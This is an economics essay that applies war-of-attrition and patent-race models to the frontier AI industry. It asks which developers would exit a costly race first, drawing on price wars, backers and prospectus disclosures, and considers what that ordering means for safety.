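# How a costly frontier AI race could end by attrition: who would leave first, and what that would do to safety

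## What a war of attrition is, and when a technology race becomes one

A war of attrition is a contest in which each side uses up resources to stay in, and the prize goes to whoever is left when the others quit. The model comes from biology, where it helped explain how animals settle disputes without fighting. Economists later applied it to price wars, bargaining and shrinking industries. The race to build the most capable artificial intelligence could also end this way. A few frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, pay every year for chips, electricity and staff. One of them might win outright, or revenue might disappoint and developers might drop out one by one until those left can make a profit.

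The order in which developers leave could matter for safety, because those that remain will decide how carefully to build the most powerful systems. The number that remain may matter too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model in which a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and in its calibrated cases total risk rises as labs join. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that a firm with no active rival would stop advancing its technology no later than two competing firms would. A developer short of cash may also cut its safety work or take a large gamble before it leaves.

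### The game and its equilibrium

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, studied "displays", contests without physical contact in which the animal that carries on longer wins. The winner spends as much time and energy as the loser. The only stable strategy is to persist for an unpredictable time. If every animal persisted for exactly ten minutes, one that persisted for eleven would win every contest. A very long fixed time fails too, because once each contestant spends time and energy worth more than half the prize, the average contestant loses by taking part, and an animal that leaves immediately does better.

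In the business version, two identical firms each lose c a year for as long as both stay. When one leaves, it gets nothing, and the other collects the survivor's prize, V, which is the extra profit a firm expects once enough rivals have left. Morgan's *Supplemental Notes on Wars of Attrition* (2005) sets V equal to the present value of a monopolist's cash earnings. If the survivor expected to earn an extra $10 billion a year forever and the interest rate were 10%, V would be $100 billion.

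The equilibrium follows from a comparison that each firm can make at any moment. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, sets it out in one line. Suppose the rival quits at a rate of λ a year. Staying for one more short interval, dt, costs c·dt. It also brings a chance of λ·dt that the rival leaves during that interval, and that chance is worth λ·V·dt. If the gain is larger than the cost, the firm should stay whatever happens. If it is smaller, the firm should go now. The firm is willing to keep its rival guessing only when the two are equal:

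c·dt = λ·V·dt, and so λ = c/V.

The same reasoning applies to the other firm, so each has a quitting rate of c/V, which is the chance per year that a firm still in the contest leaves. The chance that a firm would still be willing to stay after t years is e^(−ct/V), an exponential distribution. Bishop and Cannings extended the analysis in 1978 to a general class of symmetric contests. Under their theorem, every length of stay in a stable mixture must have the same expected payoff. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) use this theorem to show that the exponential rule is the only evolutionarily stable one.

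Suppose each firm's burn, the cash it loses in a year after revenue, is $20 billion, and the prize is $100 billion. Each firm then quits at a rate of 20% a year. The combined rate is 40%, so the first exit comes after 1/0.4 = 2.5 years on average. By then the two firms have spent an average of 2 × $20 billion × 2.5 = $100 billion, which equals the whole prize. Each firm has an even chance of winning $100 billion and spends $50 billion on average, so its expected gain is zero.

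The length of the contest varies widely around the average. There is about a 33% chance that one firm leaves within the first year, and about a 14% chance that both are still there after five. In contests that last that long, each firm has spent at least $100 billion, so even the winner has lost money. Faster spending shortens the contest without raising the average total spent. If each firm spends $40 billion a year, the first exit comes after 15 months on average, and joint spending by then still averages $100 billion.

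With more than two firms, each has a reason to wait for another to leave first. In *The War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (2012), players leave one at a time, and each one's average willingness to wait grows with the number of rivals. If five firms each spend $20 billion a year, and one exit raises the value of every remaining firm by $100 billion, each firm quits at a rate of only 5% a year, because any of its four rivals might leave first. On average, the first exit takes four years and the five firms spend $400 billion by then, which equals what the exit is worth to the four that remain.

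The model draws exit dates from an exponential distribution to represent what rivals can't predict about each other, not to describe how boards of directors decide. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, replace this randomness with private information, so that each firm knows its own costs but has to guess the other's. *War of Attrition*, a report on 3,800 laboratory contests over market exit, found that people playing this version left at times reasonably close to the model's predictions. This gives some support to the model's logic, although the subjects had no shareholders to answer to or data centres to pay for.

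The symmetric equilibrium isn't the only one. In another, one firm leaves on the first day because it expects the other never to leave, and the other stays because it expects the first to leave. Nothing is wasted in that case. Maynard Smith showed that any difference both sides can see, even one unrelated to strength, can settle who gives way. In an experiment by Hans Kummer that he cites, a male baboon that had spent 15 minutes with a female kept her, and a second male that had watched them avoided a fight. When the roles were reversed with another female, the same two males switched their behaviour. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found similarly lopsided outcomes when contestants have private information. The basic game therefore predicts either delay and waste or an immediate surrender, but doesn't determine which firm surrenders. Predicting who leaves first requires some difference between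 the firms, such as their costs, cash or size.

### When a race turns into attrition

In an ordinary technology race, such as a race for a patent, competitors spend money to go faster, and the first to finish wins. In a war of attrition, they spend it to stay in longer, and the contest ends when somebody gives up. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, define attrition by two features: the payoff from conceding falls the longer a player has waited, and at any moment a player does better if the other concedes first. In what economists call a preemption game, by contrast, moving first wins, and the leader's advantage creates pressure to act early (Stańczak and Struski, 2026, *A Reverse War of Attrition*).

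An industry can shift from a race to be first into a war of attrition. In Hendricks's model of firms adopting a new technology, the first adopter has the advantage early on and the follower has it later, so firms rush to adopt at first and then wait for each other to move. In frontier AI, much depends on how long a technical lead lasts. The journalist 心怡 (2026), in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, a Chinese article about AI spending and price wars, counts 21 changes at the top of LMArena, a public ranking of models, over 39 months. The longest stay at the top was five months. A leaderboard is a crude measure of advantage, and a developer that automated its own research might open a gap that rivals couldn't close. But if each lead disappears before it has paid for itself, no developer reaches a point where it has won.

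Besides short leads, a war of attrition requires recurring costs. If a developer could train one excellent model and sell it for ten years, it would have little reason to leave after paying for the training, however bad the market. If the model is outdated within months, the developer must pay for another or fall behind. Revenue must also fall short of the cost of staying at the frontier while all current rivals remain, and the market must become profitable once some of them leave. If it wouldn't, the prize V is zero and every developer should leave at once. V may also be too small to be worth waiting for if new entrants can replace those who left or free models hold prices down.

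China's market has already produced something close to this pattern. In May 2024, by 心怡's account, the developer DeepSeek cut the price of access to its model to a hundredth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. Within about two weeks, ByteDance was advertising prices 99.3% below the industry's, Alibaba had cut its own by 97%, and Baidu was offering its main models for free. The large companies could recover their losses by renting out computing power, but the start-ups couldn't. It cost the start-ups more to run a model than the large companies were charging, so they lost money on every sale. In January 2025 one of them, 01.AI, gave up training very large models. By August 2025, more than 70% of the 17 suppliers in one survey were raising prices. The sequence fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that exits caused the increases, since the models also improved and customers may have been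 willing to pay more.

Danger can produce attrition even among profitable firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, advancing the technology raises the risk of a disaster that ends every firm's profits, and a firm that stops advancing can go on selling what it has. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does too. If each can immediately see the other stop, both do. If that information is delayed, each prefers to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, and the result is a war of attrition in which waiting risks disaster. Firms in this model stop because of the risk, whereas a developer that leaves because of weak returns may have no view about risk.

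### Sunk cost and exit value

After three years, the firms that burn $20 billion a year for a $100 billion prize have each spent $60 billion. That money is gone whether a firm stays or leaves, though an executive may feel that leaving now would throw it away. Each firm still faces the same choice as on the first day, which is whether to spend another $20 billion a year for a 20% annual chance of $100 billion. So the quitting rate doesn't change, and if the contest is still running after three years, the expected time remaining is the same as it was at the start.

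Past spending does matter through what it leaves behind. Chips and data centres can be resold or rented out, which makes leaving more attractive. Contracts can make it less attractive. If a developer has promised to pay for computing capacity for years ahead, and can neither cancel nor pass the capacity on, leaving won't save that money. The cost c in the formula should therefore include only what exit would avoid. Suppose half of each firm's $20 billion burn is owed in any case. The quitting rate then falls to 10%, and the first exit takes five years on average instead of two and a half, because the contracts have made it rational for both firms to lose money for longer.

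Exit value is what a firm gets by leaving, for example from selling itself or renting out its chips. It matters because it reduces how much more a firm gets by winning than by leaving. Maynard Smith had already made a similar point about animals. Two birds that contest a territory are fighting over the difference between that territory and the next best one. He used this to explain how a population could survive even though his result was that contestants gain nothing on average, which seemed to imply that animals burn up in fighting all the energy they win as food.

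In Levin's version of the formula, the prize is what a firm gets by winning minus what it gets by leaving, and the yearly cost of staying is the burn plus the interest the firm could have earned on its exit value. Suppose that winning is worth $100 billion, as before, but that either firm could leave today with $40 billion, and that interest is 10%. The prize falls to $60 billion and the yearly cost rises to $24 billion. The quitting rate doubles to 40%, so the first exit comes after 15 months on average, half as long as it would take if leaving were worth nothing.

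Exit value also changes with the market. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) models firms that observe changing conditions and may liquidate their assets if demand falls too far. The most likely renters of an AI developer's surplus chips are other AI developers, so the chips fetch the most when rivals are short of capacity. If returns turn out weak for everyone, the survivor's prize and the exit value may fall together, which would make it unclear whether firms would leave sooner or later.

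### Forms of exit

Exit means a developer's decision to stop training frontier models, whether or not the company survives. In the clearest case, the company closes and creditors take what remains. A sale may not count as exit, because the buyer may keep training. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged into the rocket maker SpaceX in February 2026 (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*), but the merger by itself did not remove a competitor from the race. A sale to a rival is more likely to remove one. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb weaker ones in a crash like those of the railroad era.

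A developer can also leave the frontier race while the company survives. In a hiring deal, a larger firm takes on the staff who train the models and leaves most of the rest behind. 01.AI came close to this when it gave up training very large models and the team moved to Alibaba's cloud business. A developer may also stop frontier training without a deal and keep selling applications built on other companies' models. Customers may barely notice, but rivals have one fewer competitor at the frontier.

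Renting out chips is usually a partial exit, in which a developer cuts back frontier training and moves chips, staff or money to another use. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that slow connections to two other sites and a mixture of old and new chips had made Colossus 1 hard to use for training, and that SpaceX judged renting it out to be worth more than fixing it. Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that by late November more than half of SpaceX's revenue came from renting computing power to those two companies, and Musk was sidelining internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

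This kind of exit differs from the textbook one in two ways. The chips stay in the race because a competitor uses them. The exit is also reversible, since SpaceX kept its newer sites for its own AI work, and Musk has said that SpaceX can end the Anthropic deal with notice if computing power becomes scarce. A survivor whose rival might return can't count on the full V.

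## Two views that deny attrition will decide it: outright victory, and backers who never let go

A war of attrition can decide the AI race only if no developer wins by getting far ahead and somebody eventually tires of paying for the losses. Many people in AI expect AI to speed up AI research until the leading developer is out of reach. Others doubt that losses will drive anyone out, because the companies and governments behind the developers can afford to cover them for many years.

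### Races in which the laggard gives up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) explains why a firm that is only slightly behind might stop competing. In its model, firms pursue a patent by building up experience, which improves their chance of making the discovery. A firm can gain experience faster by spending more. If each firm can see how far the other has got, and the follower can't jump ahead in a single burst, even a tiny head start can settle the race. The follower knows that the leader would match any burst of effort, so it drops out to save its money.

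*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two firms that take turns moving towards a finish line. Such a game can be solved by reasoning backwards from the line. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, and on each turn a firm can move one step for $15 billion or two steps for $50 billion. The leader is two steps from the finish. The follower is three steps away and has the next turn. Without a rival, the follower would spend $45 billion on its three steps and make $55 billion in profit. But it can't finish on this turn, and if it moves any closer, the leader will pay $50 billion to finish on the next turn. The follower would lose whatever it spent, so it stops. The leader can then take its last two steps one at a time, for $30 billion.

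In the basic war of attrition, three years of spending leave both firms where they started. Here spending buys a better position, and a firm that falls far enough behind has reason to leave at once. It may still have plenty of cash when it leaves, and the firms waste little money on waiting.

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers model a race in which progress depends partly on luck. A follower has some reason to stay, because luck might help it catch up. But the leader still works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close together. A follower that falls well behind eases off, so the gap is likely to widen further.

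Automated research would strengthen this effect. If AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, a lead also helps the leader progress faster, which it doesn't do in a patent race. The leader can use its best model for research before selling access to it, so rivals can't study or imitate the model that is widening the gap.

Suppose some measure of capability doubles every six months, and a follower is three months behind. The leader's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable by that measure. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead makes them eight times as capable. The follower still reaches each level three months after the leader. So a lead can become decisive even if it stays three months long, but the leader has to use it within those three months, for instance by taking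 most of the customers or chips that its rival needs.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic put part of this argument to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October to sell shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also acknowledged that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier AI, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

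Some readers found a stronger claim in the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the core business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and thought Anthropic was claiming that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, similarly understood Anthropic to consider rapid self-improvement essential because of its competitors and China. These are the two writers' summaries, not Anthropic's wording. If they have read the document correctly, the company expects something closer to Harris and Vickers's race than to a war of attrition. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A leader in a race would reason the same way, since slowing down alone would let the follower back into the race.

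Anthropic went further in an amendment on 2 November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). The company told investors that it might soon reach the threshold its safety policy sets for explosive technical progress driven by AI. It based this on internal measurements and expectations for its next generation of models, and judged that no existing model had crossed the threshold. It also said it had no plans to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision.

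A company can face lawsuits over a misleading prospectus, so the statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. But lawyers also have good reason to list every conceivable risk, and 凤凰网 notes that sceptics see such a warning as advertising too. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that progress might or might not speed up, but neither remark shows that acceleration won't happen.

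A better objection is that AI doesn't speed up every part of research. If half the time in a research project goes on work that AI can do instantly, and the other half on training runs and human review that take as long as before, the project finishes only twice as fast. Human supervision of the kind Anthropic promises would be one of those slow parts, so a rival that gave it up might go faster.

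### The evidence of short leads

So far no developer has pulled away. The top place on LMArena has changed hands often, and the companies' fortunes have shifted nearly as quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic, long seen as the underdog, raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI, and its models had fared poorly against the competition for a while. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best downloadable model about three months behind the best one sold to the public.

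This is the leapfrogging in the title of the 1983 paper. Fudenberg and his co-authors found that competition survives when a follower can overtake, either because the research has several stages or because firms learn of each other's progress late. Frontier AI has both features. Developers keep their strongest models private for a time, and a new training method can move a company from third place to first. A lead can't make rivals give up if nobody has noticed it, and even the leader may not know how fast it is moving. Anthropic warned, in a sentence Carpenter quotes, that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards, and in the November amendment it said that it had already missed one.

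Still, the record of short leads is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes mostly from years when people did most of the research, and it covers only models that developers had released. A steady three-month lag is also what the doubling example assumed, so it is worth watching how much models improve within the lag as well as whether it lengthens.

Belief in outright victory can prolong a war of attrition even if the belief is wrong. Take the two firms that each burn $20 billion a year for a survivor's prize of $100 billion. Suppose each also thinks it has a 5% chance a year of a breakthrough worth $200 billion that would end the contest in its favour. That chance is worth $10 billion a year, so the hope that the rival will quit has to make up only the other half of the burn:

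λ = ($20 billion − $10 billion) / $100 billion = 10% a year.

Each firm now quits at half the old rate. If no breakthrough comes, the first one leaves after five years on average instead of two and a half. If each firm put its chance of a breakthrough at 10% a year, neither would ever have a reason to leave.

### Kornai's soft budget constraint

The case for endless backing starts from the Hungarian economist János Kornai's observation that state-owned firms in socialist economies could lose money for years without closing, because somebody always covered their losses. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), he described how the state might pay a subsidy, negotiate a lower tax bill, lend money without insisting on repayment, or let the firm raise its official prices to match its costs. A soft budget constraint is the expectation that a parent company, supplier or state will cover a firm's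 losses. In Kornai's account, the expectation itself is harmful, because a manager who counts on a rescue has little reason to turn down an expensive project. As a result, the firm's demand for materials and machines hardly responds to their price.

A backer may find it hard to refuse a developer more money even when it would like to. Dewatripont and Maskin explained why in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). Suppose a backer has put $30 billion into a developer that now needs another $10 billion. If the backer pays, it will get $15 billion back, and if it refuses, it gets nothing. Paying therefore leaves it $5 billion better off than refusing, even though it will have spent $40 billion to recover $15 billion and would never have started had it known. The developer can foresee the rescue, so it has less reason to be careful with the first $30 billion.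 Dewatripont and Maskin found that such rescues are less likely when lending is spread among many small lenders. By that logic, a research division inside a large company is more likely to be rescued than a developer that depends on the stock market.

In the basic game, this support makes the contest longer. If backers pay s a year towards each firm's burn, a firm saves only c − s a year by quitting, and its quitting rate falls to (c − s)/V. Support that covers half of a $20 billion burn has the same effect on timing as contracts that commit the firm to half of it, so the first exit again takes five years on average. By then the contest has consumed $200 billion, twice the prize. The firms have spent $100 billion of their own money, the same as they would have spent without help, and the backers have spent another $100 billion. If the backers cover the whole burn, the quitting rate is zero.

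Support for just one firm lengthens the contest by less in this equilibrium, to three years and four months. It could also end the contest immediately, because if everyone can see that only one firm has a patron, the other may conclude that waiting is hopeless and quit.

A backer's support doesn't eliminate the developer's losses. A backer that covers all of them also takes over the decision about when to stop. If it loses $20 billion a year for a chance at $100 billion, it is in the same position as the firm in the basic game. Its wealth protects it from running out of money, but it still has better uses for the $20 billion. A backer will never let go only if the support costs it less than it would cost an outsider, or if it gains something from the developer's survival that the developer doesn't.

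### Parents, suppliers and states

A parent company can have that sort of extra gain. If Google's owner believes AI will replace the search engine, it is defending its existing profits as well as pursuing new ones, and may reasonably accept losses that a separate company wouldn't. But a parent can also have attractive alternatives, as SpaceX did when it rented chips to its competitors.

A supplier can support a developer for less money than an outside investor can. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on that company's computing power. If the computing costs $6 billion to provide, the support costs the supplier $6 billion, while an outside investor would have paid the full $10 billion. The supplier also receives shares, reports higher sales and may get future orders. But the saving disappears if another customer would have paid $10 billion for the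 same capacity. Support therefore costs suppliers least when they have idle chips, which is probably also when developers need it most.

Anthropic has arrangements of this kind. Google and Amazon have both invested in the company, and 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) puts its computing agreements at about $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, plus $44.9 billion with Microsoft. According to the prospectus, "strategic business partners" hold most of one class of its non-voting shares.

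The same contracts could also cause a developer to fail. Mills reports that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that the company warned that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere, bring forward its debt repayments and endanger its access to computing power. Some of its suppliers are also rivals, a problem The Register raised in a passage quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Google might want to keep Anthropic as a customer or might prefer to have one less competitor.

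Suppliers have stopped funding struggling customers before. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to a young network company called Winstar, which used the money to buy Lucent's products. In April 2001, with its own finances in trouble, Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy that month. When all of a supplier's customers weaken at once, it loses sales and its loans lose value, just as those customers ask to borrow more.

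States might have more money than firms, and V might be larger for them. The argument for a national champion, a company that a government supports for the country's sake, is that AI will matter for military and economic power, so a government gains from a domestic developer's survival even if the developer's shareholders don't. Governments kept loss-making steel plants open for years, and state-linked creditors rescued the South Korean memory maker Hynix.

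But a government can want its country to lead in AI without caring which company leads. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk. As Nolan recounts, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, and in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. The government was trying to punish one of the country's leading developers, whereas under the national-champion argument it should have been helping. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks in the filing. A state that needs only one champion could support that company and let the others fail, so companies would leave the race sooner.

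### Wheeler's warning about absorption

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that regulators would have to act first to stop dominant firms from absorbing their rivals in a crash. The railroads are a strong precedent for his warning. After the Panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of America's track went into receivership. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled roughly two-thirds of the network.

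An offer to buy a weak developer makes it leave the race sooner by raising its exit value, whereas a subsidy delays its exit by making it cheaper to stay. The same large company could do both, supporting a customer for some years and then buying it when the price falls. If the buyer merged the research teams, the race would lose a competitor but keep its staff and chips.

American merger policy partly supports Wheeler's point about acting early. If a company can't pay its debts, can't reorganise in bankruptcy and has found no less harmful buyer, regulators may allow a purchase they would normally oppose. Once a developer is that close to failure, blocking the sale may just lead the company to close.

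Some developers would be hard to take over while they remain solvent. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust will choose a majority of the board, so Google and Amazon couldn't take control by buying more shares on the market. That protection is weaker in bankruptcy, where creditors are paid before shareholders, and Anthropic's suppliers would be among its largest creditors.

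### Predictions that differ from attrition

If a developer can win outright by taking the lead in AI research, its rivals should leave soon after they fall behind, some with money still in the bank, even if every firm in the market is profitable. The race models also imply that the leader will ease off once its rivals have gone. In a war of attrition, firms should hold out longer, and those that leave should be losing money, though they may be technically level with their rivals. If a rich developer stopped training frontier models within months of a competitor's breakthrough, that would be strong evidence for the outright-victory view.

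If backers never let go, years of heavy losses will not by themselves cause any exits. An exit should happen only because something changes for the backer, such as a new government or a collapse in the parent's main business, so the developer's own results should be a poor guide to when it will leave. Spending should also respond little to the price of chips, as Kornai found with the inputs of socialist firms. In a war of attrition, by contrast, a rise in costs that backers don't cover makes developers leave sooner.

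If Wheeler is right, developers will leave the race mainly by selling to their suppliers or competitors, and these sales will happen close together, during a crash. The basic war of attrition model doesn't include buyers, so it assumes a company can win only by outlasting its rivals, when it can also end the race sooner by buying them.

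## The view that the firm with the highest costs or least money leaves first

The standard equilibrium of the war of attrition predicts that when firms are unequal, the stronger one leaves first. This contradicts the common-sense view that the firm with the highest costs or the least cash leaves first. Economists had to change the model to make it match that view, which holds only under certain conditions about what firms know about each other and what they save by leaving.

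### Why the stronger firm quits more often

Suppose two developers compete for a survivor's prize of $100 billion. The strong one burns $10 billion a year and the weak one burns $40 billion. The strong firm will keep paying only if its rival has at least a 10% chance of leaving each year, because 10% of $100 billion is $10 billion. The weak firm needs a 40% chance. In the equilibrium where each firm keeps the other guessing, each must quit at exactly the rate that makes its rival indifferent between staying and going:

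strong firm's quitting rate = weak firm's burn / prize = 40% a year

weak firm's quitting rate = strong firm's burn / prize = 10% a year

So the strong firm quits four times as often, and it is the first to leave four times out of five.

A firm's own costs have no effect on its quitting rate here. If the weak firm's burn doubled to $80 billion, its quitting rate would stay the same and the strong firm's would double. The same oddity explains the earlier example of a backer that pays half of one firm's burn. In that equilibrium, the firm with the backer leaves first two times out of three.

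Few economists believe this result. Levin calls it strange and suggests that the weaker firm would more realistically leave at once. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the equilibrium "quirky". Abbring, Campbell and Yang (2026), in *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly*, exclude it by considering only equilibria in which a firm with better technology never leaves while a worse one stays. They do so partly because more profitable firms survive more often, as Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found in 2008. That finding is a good reason to reject the prediction, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the model.

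One answer is that the model leaves out stubborn firms. Suppose there is a 1% chance that each firm will never leave, perhaps because its founder would rather go bankrupt than give up. The longer the contest lasts, the surer each firm becomes that its rival is stubborn. At the quitting rates above, a strong firm that wasn't stubborn would have left within about eleven and a half years, and a weak one within 46 years. But in equilibrium the two dates have to be the same, because a firm that isn't stubborn will leave as soon as it knows its rival never will.

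Levin shows that the dates can match only if the weak firm often leaves at the start, so a small doubt about whether the rival is bluffing is enough to reverse the prediction. With these numbers, the weak firm leaves on the first day 97% of the time, or 82% if the chance of stubbornness is 10% instead of 1%.

Myatt extends this to firms that don't know how much their rival values the prize. The firm that looks weaker then almost always leaves at once, even if it is actually the stronger one. This result holds when each firm has a tiny chance of being unable to leave, or when the contest has a very distant time limit. If that chance is larger or the time limit is nearer, the weaker-looking firm leaves quickly instead of instantly, and firms that look nearly equal still fight. A developer that could persuade its rivals it had the deepest reserves might therefore win without having them, which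 would give it a reason to announce enormous data centres early.

### Private costs

Fudenberg and Tirole removed the oddity differently. Their model keeps each firm's costs private and also allows some chance that those costs are low enough for the firm to profit even if both firms stay.

That chance eliminates the lopsided outcomes of the basic game. Suppose firm A plans to stay forever, whatever its costs, and firm B plans to leave on the first day. If B's costs are low, it will stay regardless. So if B is still there on the second day, A should conclude that B will never leave, and A should leave if its own costs are high. B can predict this, so even with middling costs it would wait to see whether A leaves. These plans are therefore not an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium left is one in which firms with higher costs leave earlier.

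Suppose each firm earns $10 billion a year before fixed costs while both stay, and would earn $30 billion a year if its rival left. Each firm's fixed costs are equally likely to be any amount from zero to $40 billion a year, and the interest rate is 10%. A firm with fixed costs of $20 billion loses $10 billion a year while it waits. Alone it would make $10 billion a year, which is worth $100 billion today, so it will wait as long as its rival has at least a 10% chance of leaving each year. A firm with fixed costs of $25 billion loses $15 billion a year while it waits, and being alone would be worth only $50 billion to it. It needs at least a 30% chance, so it would leave earlier.

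The chance that the rival will leave is high at first and then falls, because the firms with the highest costs go early. If F is the highest level of fixed costs, in billions of dollars, that a remaining firm could still have, the equilibrium condition is:

chance per year that the rival leaves = (F − 10) / [(30 − F) / 0.10]

The top of the fraction is the yearly loss of a firm with costs of F, and the bottom is what that firm would gain by surviving. Solving for how F falls over time gives each firm's exit date.

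| Fixed costs per year | Profit or loss while both stay | Profit or loss alone | How long the firm waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | −$22 billion | −$2 billion | Leaves at once |
| $25 billion | −$15 billion | $5 billion | 3 months |
| $20 billion | −$10 billion | $10 billion | 1 year 8 months |
| $15 billion | −$5 billion | $15 billion | 7 years |
| $9 billion | $1 billion | $21 billion | Never leaves |

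A firm whose rival is still in the race after two years knows that the rival's fixed costs are below $20 billion. Fudenberg and Tirole describe this growing pessimism. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, extends the model to more than two firms and again finds that the firm with the highest fixed costs leaves first. Each exit raises the remaining firms' profits, so for a while no other firm considers leaving.

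The two firms in the example have the same revenue, so comparing their costs is enough, but real developers also differ in revenue. Levin notes that a firm whose costs and prize both double is no weaker than before. A developer that spends twice as much as its rival could be just as willing to stay if it would also gain twice as much business when the rival left. The prediction should therefore be about costs relative to the prize, which is harder to observe. Competitors can read about Anthropic's costs in its prospectus, but a research division inside a large company can keep much of that information private.

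### Five firms and room for two

In the cases discussed so far, the contest ends when one firm leaves. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) model a contest in which several firms must leave. If five developers are in a market that can support two, the model has the two weakest leave immediately, while the other three hold out until one of them leaves. In general, the field shrinks at once to one more firm than the market can support.

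While all five firms remain, the one due to leave next would gain from waiting through the last few days before its planned exit only if three rivals left in those same days. The chance of that is negligible, so it would save money by leaving slightly earlier. The same is true of any planned exit date after the start, so the firm leaves at the start. The next-weakest firm would then need two rivals to leave within a short time, so it also leaves at the start. Once three firms are left, only one more has to leave, and waiting becomes a reasonable gamble.

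The earlier example, in which five firms waited four years on average for the first exit, doesn't contradict this, because one exit there was enough to raise the value of the other four. When three exits must happen before any firm benefits, the weakest firms have little to gain by waiting.

The result depends on the assumption that a firm's costs end when it leaves. Bulow and Klemperer contrast this with a battle over technical standards, in which a company that has given up on its own format keeps losing money until the industry settles on one. If leaving saves nothing until the contest ends, a firm's exit date doesn't depend on how many others must leave or on what they do. In an intermediate case, a firm that has left still pays 10% of its former costs until the contest ends. By Levin's formula, the weakest of the five then waits a hundredth as long before leaving as it would if it kept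 paying in full, and the next to leave waits a tenth as long.

A start-up that sells only its own models comes close to satisfying this assumption. A large software company might not, because even after it stopped training frontier models, it might have to keep giving away AI features in its other products until the price war ended. It would then save less by leaving early. Payments for committed compute don't give a firm that has left a stake in when the contest ends, because they fall due on the same dates however long the other firms fight.

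If every firm knows how much the prize is worth to the others, a shakeout can also happen all at once. Levin describes an equilibrium in which all five firms hold on at first, but when one leaves, two more follow immediately because everyone expects the first exit to decide which two firms win. This would look like a panic to outsiders, although each firm would be behaving rationally.

It would be hard to explain with this model why five loss-making developers stayed for years in a market with room for two. They might disagree about how many developers the market can support, or have backers who cover their losses. Each exit might also help all the remaining developers, as in Takahashi's model.

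### The long purse

A firm may want to stay in the race but run out of money. *Cutthroat Competition and the Long Purse* (Telser, 1966) analyses price wars in which one firm can afford to lose money for longer than the other. If both firms know which will run out of money first, the poorer one may give up long before it does.

Suppose two developers each spend $20 billion a year competing for a $100 billion prize. One has $40 billion in cash, the other has much more, and neither can raise additional money. The richer firm knows it will have to wait two years at most, at a cost of $40 billion, so it will never quit. The poorer firm can see this and should leave on the first day with its $40 billion unspent.

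A bigger reserve doesn't help the poorer firm if its rival's is bigger. Suppose the poorer firm has $120 billion, enough for six years. During the last five of those years, the richer firm would never quit, because waiting for the poorer firm to run out of money would cost it no more than the prize is worth. The poorer firm therefore has no reason to stay past the first year. That means the richer firm needs to wait only one year, so it won't quit during that year either, and the poorer firm should again leave at the start. Levin's general rule is that a firm certain to run out of money at a known date shouldn't begin the fight.

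Stańczak and Struski list several later models of this kind, in which a firm pays for the contest from a limited fund and has to concede when the fund runs out. Telser also saw that if both firms can predict the result, they would do better to agree on a sale than to fight a price war. The long-purse theory thus gives a reason for Wheeler's worry that rich companies will absorb weak ones.

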